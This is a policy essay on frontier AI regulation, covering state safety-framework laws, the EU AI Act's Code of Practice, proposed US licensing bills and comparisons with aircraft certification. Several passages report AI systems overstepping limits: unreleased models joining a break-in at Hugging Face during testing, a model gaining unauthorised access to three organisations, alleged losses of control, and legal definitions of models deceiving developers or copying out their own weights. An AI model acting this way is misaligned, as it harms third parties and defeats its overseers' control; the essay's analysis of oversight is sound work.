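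The two arrangements also differ in who can undo them. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI must notify California before it changes the corresponding rights of its nonprofit. Anthropic did not begin as a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission in the same way. Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors ignore its public purpose, but only if they hold a large enough stake, so people whom an unsafe model might harm cannot use that right unless they own that many shares.

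### Conditions that suppliers and customers could set

A frontier developer also depends on companies that could refuse to deal with it. A cloud provider's contract could, for example, allow a developer to start a large training run only after an outside evaluator had confirmed that the previous model met a security standard. The provider would need a right to inspect the evaluation records, because it could not tell from electricity use and invoices whether the model had passed. If the developer started the run without that confirmation, the provider could suspend the machines within hours, and the developer would then have to challenge the suspension in court.

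Suspension would be a much better remedy than damages. Contract damages compensate the injured party for its own losses, but an unsafe model mostly harms people outside the contract. A cloud provider might lose nothing from the breach and could even profit from the extra computing time. The contract could set the damages in advance, but American courts may refuse to enforce an amount that looks like a punishment.

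Cloud providers sometimes suspend customers over how they use a service. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a mass scale. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content, so The Guardian did much of the detection. Suspending a frontier developer would also cost Microsoft far more. In the October 2025 deal, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

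Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, has used a software licence to restrict how buyers use its products. The licence for the software that runs its GeForce consumer graphics cards has barred their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. The rule protects sales of more expensive chips, not safety, but the same kind of licence could include a safety condition. Nvidia would have little commercial reason to add one that made its largest customers buy less.

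Funders have more influence before they hand over the money. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation wanted to influence how OpenAI handled safety. The arrangement gave it a voice but included no rule that could stop a model, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021. An investor could instead release money in instalments, each conditional on an independent safety review. Investors would have to want this condition even when they expect to profit from a quick release, and a developer with many willing backers could refuse it.

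Insurers can make tests a condition of cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, links insurance for AI agents to its own standard and to independent testing. This could work well for frequent, modest losses, such as an agent giving customers wrong refunds, because the insurer can learn from claims which precautions help. Insurers have no such record of claims for catastrophes, and the losses from one could exceed any insurer's funds, so they may exclude the risk instead of managing it. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

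In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as systems that largely determine decisions about people's rights or safety, before using it. Agencies had a year to comply and then had to stop using any system that fell short, unless a senior official granted a waiver. The rule restricts only agencies' own use, so a developer whose system falls short can still sell it to other customers. The rule does not cover national security systems.

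A large customer can also press a developer to loosen its safety restrictions. In early 2026 the US Defense Department insisted that Anthropic allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed that contract.

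## Laws that enforce published safety frameworks in Europe and three US states

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that covers every large frontier developer, whereas a contract binds only the companies that sign it. The laws are similar, and each requires developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. A developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law, and the state can seek a fine. The European Union's AI Act also relies on company frameworks, but it separately requires developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A regulator can enforce that duty even against a company that has fully followed its framework.

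### One template for three states

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. The text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is one that has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

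The revenue test leaves out some companies that could build dangerous models. A start-up could raise billions of dollars and train a model above the threshold without needing a safety framework, because it has very little revenue. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about any model it released, but the fines for breaking these duties apply only to large developers.

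A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets and tests its capability thresholds, what protections it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it secures the weights of unreleased models. The company must also describe how it reviews the risks before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. The law leaves the content of the answers to the company, including where to set the thresholds.

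The company must then make three kinds of report. By the time it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another schedule it specifies, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also report any "critical safety incident".

New York and Illinois copied most of this, sometimes word for word. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and the same ten subjects, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. The main differences are in timing, penalties and verification:

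| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration, 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred | Same as New York |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
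| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency, and the attorney general for incidents |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Few events trigger the 72-hour deadline. In all three states, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher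 catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

California's lawsuit alleges 80 or more losses of control. If nobody was hurt in them, OpenAI would have had to report only the cases that involved this kind of deception. The Hugging Face break-in may have qualified on that ground, though this is debatable. Most near misses could therefore go unreported under a law meant to warn officials of growing danger.

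### What a state can do about a weak framework

No official in the three states can reject a framework because its thresholds are too high or its protections too weak. A company could comply while setting its biological threshold at the ability to design and produce a new pathogen without human help, which none of its current models would reach. A framework must address all ten subjects, but addressing one poorly would not be a violation.

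The laws also give no agency the power to order a model off the market. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This rule resembles a licence, but the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, it also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The new office can write rules to carry out the act and can consider requiring more information from developers, but the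 act does not clearly let it set minimum protections.

A company can lower its own standard at any time without anyone's approval. It must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The justification doesn't have to be a good one, but a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk would break the law.

Anthropic has further reduced its legal exposure by keeping two documents. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet that law and others, and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. Two months later, it dropped the pause rule from the voluntary policy, not from the framework it had written for California. The outcome would have been much the same with a single document, because Anthropic would have had to publish the new version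 with its reasons, which it did anyway.

The separation might not hold up in court. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. That also describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, so an attorney general could argue that Anthropic has to follow both. The ban on false statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document, so Anthropic can't falsely claim to be following its voluntary policy, although it is free to change that policy.

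There is a reasonable case for having two documents, because a company can then set ambitious goals in a voluntary policy without risking a fine each time it falls short. But readers need to know which promises the state can enforce, and the bolder ones may be in the voluntary policy, which it probably can't enforce.

### The Illinois audits

California and New York receive reports from developers but have no regular way to check them. The law firm Akerman noted, before Illinois acted, that neither state had a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Whistleblowers may partly make up for this, since SB 53 forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation.

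Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an outside firm, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

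The auditor must then report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Skipping the audit is itself a violation. A bad result carries no automatic penalty, but it would give the attorney general much of the evidence needed to sue.

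If a framework promised that hired attackers would spend 500 hours on every new model and the logs showed 310, the auditor would catch the shortfall. But if the framework promised only 50 hours and the company delivered them, the auditor would have to find that it complied, even if 50 hours was far too few. The act also entitles state officials only to a copy of the report with the developer's redactions, so they might have to open an investigation to see the rest. How auditors should test a developer's claims is a separate and harder problem.

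### Europe's rule against going ahead

The European AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act contains little detail on how to do this, and independent experts supplied it in the Safety and Security chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

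Signing the Code is voluntary. A company may instead show that it complies with the Act in some other way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

A company that signs has to work through four steps before it puts a model on the European market:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
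2. It defines risk tiers for each of these, based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.
3. It decides what level of risk is acceptable and explains why. It has to leave a safety margin, since a test may fail to bring out a model's full ability and users may find ways round the safeguards.
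4. It goes ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

Under the Code's second step, a company always needs at least one tier above its current model. This addresses a problem from 2023, when Anthropic left level 4 largely undefined.

The fourth step is stronger than anything in the state laws. It applies to developing and using a model as well as releasing it, so it can hold back training and internal deployment. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must add protections and repeat the assessment before proceeding. Where necessary, it must also keep the model off the market or withdraw it.

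The company makes this judgement itself but must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Its Model Report must give a detailed justification for accepting the risk, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and the results of all relevant tests. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can form their own view. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report with the main justification without delay.

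Incident reporting is also broader in Europe than in the United States. Companies must file a first report within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The five-day rule expressly covers cyberattacks and models that copy their own weights out of the company's systems, even if nobody is injured.

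A signatory can still rewrite its framework, but it must record what it changed and why, send the AI Office the full text within five business days of approving it, and keep the framework at least at the state of the art. A European official can therefore object that a new threshold is too lax, which no American state official can do under these laws.

### The AI Office's powers and first requests

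For the first year, the AI Office could advise developers but not penalise them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

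A developer does not need the AI Office's permission to release a model. The office uses these powers after release, and it prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues".

The EU delayed other parts of the Act through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, the amendment extended the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some uses in hiring and education. Enforcement against general-purpose models began on schedule a week after the amendment took effect, though models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendment also widened the AI Office's role, giving it exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital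 Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

Most of the leading developers signed the Code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but it must still obey the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it does.

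The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received one. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

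Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a broadcaster's report that the AI Office had written to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office considered insufficient. In October the Commission confirmed that its requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. By early December the office had not announced a fine or ordered any model off the market.

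Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that it does not. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and most of the duties fall on companies that place a model on the market. On this reading, OpenAI had no obligations under the Act for the unreleased models that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

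The Commission can answer that its July 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main pre-training run, and that signatories have agreed to manage risks throughout that life. This argument works well for a model that the company later sells in Europe, because its testing is then part of a regulated product's history, but less well for a model that never leaves the company. The Code can't settle the question because it is voluntary and can't extend the law. Until a court rules, it is uncertain how far the Act applies to internal deployment, although internal models have caused the most serious incidents so far.

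### One model under both systems

The developer in the earlier example has a framework that forbids release until hired attackers have spent 500 hours trying to extract instructions for making a pathogen and failed. Suppose it is March 2028, and the company has annual revenue of $20 billion and has signed the Code. Two weeks before the planned launch, a trial shows that the new model gives novices substantial help with making a pathogen. The model has crossed the company's threshold, and the filter meant to protect it won't be ready until June.

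The trial result is not a critical safety incident in any of the three states, so the company doesn't have to report it within 72 hours or 15 days. It can keep using the model in-house, because its framework restricts only release. It then has three options in the United States:

- It can wait until June, as its framework requires.
- It can release the model in March anyway. Each state could then sue for up to $1 million for this first violation, or $3 million in all. The company takes in that much in about 80 minutes.
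- It can change "500 hours" to "50 hours" in its framework, run the shorter test and release the model if the attackers fail. If it makes the change on 10 March, it has until 9 April to publish the new text and its reasons.

The third option carries some legal risk because the statutes don't specify whether a company may rely on a new version of its framework before publishing it. An attorney general could argue that the old version applied until then. A careful company would publish the new version first and release the model the next day. The Illinois auditor would later compare the company's conduct with the new framework and could find nothing wrong.

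The shorter test wouldn't help here, because attackers get past the filter in an afternoon. The company would have to weaken the requirement further, for example by asking only that it commission a test and record the results, which the laws would also allow.

In Europe the company must decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. It would struggle to conclude that it is while the filter is so easy to defeat. The Code then requires the company to keep the model off the European market until it has better protections and has repeated the assessment. The company must also consider whether continued internal use is acceptable, which its own framework does not address.

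If the company weakened its framework instead, the AI Office would receive the full new text within five business days and the Model Report at about the time of the launch. Officials could ask why 50 hours was enough, test the model themselves and request its withdrawal. The maximum fine would be about $600 million, 200 times the combined American figure. But the model would already be on sale, so if officials took six weeks to decide, Europeans could use it during that time.

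The company might therefore launch in the United States in March and in Europe in June. Europeans would gain little from the delay if someone in another country used the model to make a pathogen that spread to Europe.

### Objections from both sides

Companies and their lawyers object to the burden. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn corporate clients of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. The laws do differ, and Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, point to New York's 72-hour deadline and its new office that can make rules. The White House has taken up the complaint with an order that seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could remove much of the patchwork with a single law.

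The complaint is weaker for these three laws than for state AI laws in general. They share a core template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so a developer can write one framework and meet the shortest deadline. The full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

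Europe requires much more work from companies. A company with one of the most capable models on the market must generally update its Model Report every six months and repeat the full assessment before it releases a significant change. The Code reduces this work somewhat by exempting a model from parts of the process if it is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed. When Meta refused to sign the Code, it complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went far beyond the Act. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger, because nobody can say in advance what the AI Office will accept.

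Critics on the other side object that companies set their own standards. Akerman describes the approach as a "buyer beware" transparency requirement that leaves the public to judge. The laws can also penalise caution. A developer that promises 500 hours of test attacks and completes 450 has broken the law, while a rival that promises only ten hours and completes them has complied, so lawyers will advise companies to promise less.

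Supporters can reply that legislators had no agreed safety standard to write into law, and that regilators have managed other hazards without one. American meat plants, for example, also choose their own safety limits. But government inspectors visit those plants, and microbiologists can identify contaminated meat. The state AI laws have no inspectors, and Illinois's auditors will check only whether a developer followed its published framework. Publication does help outsiders compare companies and embarrass the weakest. That pressure may work better on firms that sell to the public than on firms that mostly use their models in-house.

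The European approach only partly answers this objection. The AI Office can reject the bar a company sets, but the Code judges that bar mainly against the state of the art. Its glossary defines best practice as whatever developers of such models accept as the best way to manage the risks at a given time. The AI Office therefore has an obvious ground for complaint when one company drops a protection that its rivals keep. If they all drop it, officials would have to rely on the Act's general duty to mitigate risk, with no industry standard to cite.

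## Licences to train or release models in the US federal bills of 2026

Under the European and state laws, a developer can sell a model before any official has examined it. A licensing requirement stops the developer from proceeding until a regulator agrees. This matters most when the evidence is ambiguous or nobody has had time to study it. The developer must then make the case for the model first, rather than officials having to make the case against it while customers are already using it.

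By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would let the government block a dangerous model, but only one would create a full licensing system.

### What a regulator can license

A regulator can license a company or any of the steps the company takes with a model:

- A company licence allows an organisation to develop frontier models at all. The regulator examines its security, staff, testing and records, and one approval covers many models.
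- A training licence covers one large run, which the regulator has to judge from a plan.
- An internal deployment licence comes after training and before employees put the model to work, so officials can test the model itself.
- A release licence holds back only sale or publication.

The Hugging Face break-in shows why it matters whether a licence covers release, internal deployment or the company itself. A release licence would not have covered the OpenAI models involved, which were unreleased. An internal deployment licence might not have covered them either, because they were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation of the kind a developer would run to get the licence. A company licence could have helped by requiring properly isolated test environments before the company tested any model's hacking skills.

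### Federal approvals before a licensing law

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models. Licensed companies would have had to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents.

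Two years later the same senators proposed a bill that attached the condition to the model. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the bill would have barred developers from deploying an advanced system commercially until the system met safety criteria in a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. The programme was also meant to help Congress regulate AI by supplying the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" needed for federal oversight, according to the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

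Congress did not pass the bill, but by the summer of 2026 the executive branch was controlling some releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used a 2018 export-control law to require a licence for the public distribution of a frontier model. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office questioning the move, names Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 as a preview for a few trusted partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, concludes that government approval for the release of frontier models has become an established practice.

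OpenAI's launch had a gated step and a judge, but no published requirement that the company could point to if officials refused.

### The three bills

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the bills for Transformer, an AI news site. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who tests the models and how much power the government has over a release:

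| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Power over a release | The government can block a dangerous model | The government must approve the model first | The government sets standards the model must meet, and can block it |
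| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Direct limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | Yes |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Trahan has revised the July bill | Schiff introduced it on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these bills. Trahan led the original version with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, which drops the original's ban on new state rules about the same subjects.

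The July version shows in detail how a government could block models without licensing them. As the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains, its duties rise with the size of the developer:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report for each model it deploys.
- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, which has to meet federal minimum requirements, and undergo a yearly audit.
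- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a verification organisation to assess it continuously.

The government would license the verifiers but would not require developers to hold a licence. A verifier would judge whether a company had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is permissive if the verifier only compares expected benefits with expected losses. A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would pass even with a 5 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $50 billion. The standard would also allow a more useful model to be more dangerous.

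If a verifier found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime.

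Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, although it is not a pure licensing law. Government evaluators would test models before both internal and public deployment. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so OpenAI might have had to compensate Hugging Face without proof that it had been careless. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI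 research.

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process and civil penalties. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, it would grow 27-fold in those 18 months, or 729-fold if progress runs at twice that pace. The standards could therefore first apply to models far more capable than any their drafters had seen.

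In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Under it, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act and the state laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, so these thresholds are not unusually lax. Hashim (2026) objects more broadly, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The July FRONTIER Act carries some of the same risk. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, which could rule out the use of export controls.

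In a November essay, Amodei went further and outlined legislation that would combine risk assessments, testing and audits with evaluators inside the companies. It would also set limits on speed to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

None of the three bills is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### The unfinished filter under each bill

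The developer in the earlier example has a model that helps novices make a pathogen, and its filter won't be ready until June 2028. Suppose each bill has fully taken effect and the company wants to launch in March.

Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to apply for approval. Because its filter is so weak, it would probably fail and have to wait until June, but its employees could still use the model to develop a successor.

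Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would have tested the model before the company used it in-house. They might allow biologists and engineers to work on the filter but forbid the company from using the model for research on its successor.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the company could launch unless the Secretary stopped it. The verifier would report the trial result only if it considered the risk imminent. The company would object that a trial of novices working with harmless microbes showed nothing about a real attack. If the Secretary disagreed and issued a provisional order on 15 March, the order would expire on 29 April. A final order could then run until 28 July, which would give the engineers enough time to finish. The outcome could be the same as under a licence, but only if an official acted in time and could defend the decision at a hearing.

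### What aircraft certification requires

Aviation shows what a regulator needs to make a licence work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design before it may carry passengers. It also certifies the manufacturer's production system and each individual plane.

A licensing system first needs a test that predicts harm. In aviation, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a prototype for that long, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two independent sensors fail in the same hour is 10<sup>-5</sup> × 10<sup>-5</sup> = 10<sup>-10</sup>, which meets the standard. A single sensor would fail 10,000 times too often.

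Engineers can't yet do this calculation for a frontier model because they don't know the failure rates of its parts, or even what the relevant parts are. They also can't get much safety by adding copies, because copies share the same weights and a trick that defeats one will usually defeat them all.

The regulator also needs staff who can judge the evidence. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, which it approved in 2017 as a modification of a 1960s design. An automatic system that could push the plane's nose down on the basis of a single sensor contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing had not classed a failure of this system as catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would respond within seconds. It also made the system more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers did not know this.

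The third requirement is the power to revoke approval and the willingness to use it. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. It grounded them in March 2019, after a second crash and after most other countries had grounded them, and kept them grounded for 20 months. An AI regulator could similarly order a company to switch off a model that runs on its own servers. But if the company had published the weights, people would already have copies, so approval for an open-weight release would be effectively permanent.

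### Objections to licensing

The lack of a reliable test is the most serious objection, because it makes most of the others worse. Without one, a regulator will take longer to decide, rely more on the company's explanations and find it easier to refuse a company it dislikes.

Supporters of licensing can reply that officials can already check some important things, such as whether attackers can extract weapons advice within 500 hours, whether a test environment is connected to the internet and how many employees can copy the weights. A licence could set standards for these before anyone knows how to measure alignment. This is a good argument for a licence with modest requirements. A law that demanded proof of safety would either halt every frontier model or, more likely, push officials to accept weak evidence as proof.

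Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verifiers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can, so the government should rely on competing verifiers that are accountable for real-world outcomes. Verifiers could update their tests faster than an agency can rewrite a regulation. But they would have to rely on the same science as an agency, and if developers choose their own verifier, lenient ones may win more business.

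How long reviews take depends largely on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one blueprint for AI governance, warns that a gate would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It also suggests that, with only about five frontier companies, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. The workload looks manageable. If five companies each submitted a model every two months, the regulator would have 30 reviews a year. If each review took six weeks, four teams of 20 people could handle them. Hiring those 80 people would be harder than funding their posts, because frontier developers want the same specialists.

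Congress could also set a deadline for each decision, but would then have to choose what happened when the regulator missed it. If the model could go ahead automatically, an overworked agency would let through models it had not finished reviewing. If the model stayed blocked, the agency's delays would hold up developers.

Developers have good reason to fear arbitrary licence refusals. With licensing power, an administration could punish a company more directly than the Defense Department did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. But the government already holds back models without a licensing law. The Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) therefore calls for a statutory framework, so that companies and their customers can understand the rules.

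A statute could require officials to apply published criteria, give reasons and defend a refusal in court. The July FRONTIER Act would also make the Secretary state the conditions for lifting an order and lift it once the developer had met them. These are improvements on a private request from the White House. They would help a small developer less, because it might run out of money before it won its appeal. Courts may also hesitate to overrule officials on technical questions or national security.

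Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, can begin before the agency exists. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, and OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Developers had a commercial reason to like the July version, which would have spared them new state rules on the same subjects, though a company's support doesn't show that a bill is weak. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. That would address who writes the rules, but it would do less about an agency that has to ask the companies how their models work, as the FAA had to ask Boeing about its planes. The SAFE AI Act's government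 evaluators could develop their own expertise, though they might also grow sympathetic to the colleagues they saw every day.

The barrier to entry is the easiest of the problems to limit, because legislators can exempt small companies. A $20 million review would equal 2 percent of the spending at which the July FRONTIER Act classifies a developer as "large". Delay could hurt a newcomer more than fees, since an established company can earn money from its existing products while it waits. An exemption would also cover any small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

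### Licensing the company or the model

Whether a small company should need a licence depends partly on whether the law regulates companies or models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies. They would identify the largest developers by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development, and apply rules to how those developers work.

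They have two main reasons. First, the computing power used in training is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, partly because reasoning models gain much of their ability from thinking for longer when they answer. Second, many of the risks come from the company's conduct, such as how it protects weights, uses unreleased models and runs experiments. A rule about one finished model would not cover these risks. The 2026 break-ins during testing have since strengthened this argument.

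A rule that applies to models also has to define "a model", which is hard when a company retrains its systems continuously. Requiring a new licence for every update would give the regulator too much work, but requiring none would let a company get approval for a weak version and then make it much more capable. The July FRONTIER Act would have the regulator define a "substantial modification" within 180 days. Much can depend on that definition, as it did with the 737 MAX, because Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep a very different plane within an old approval.

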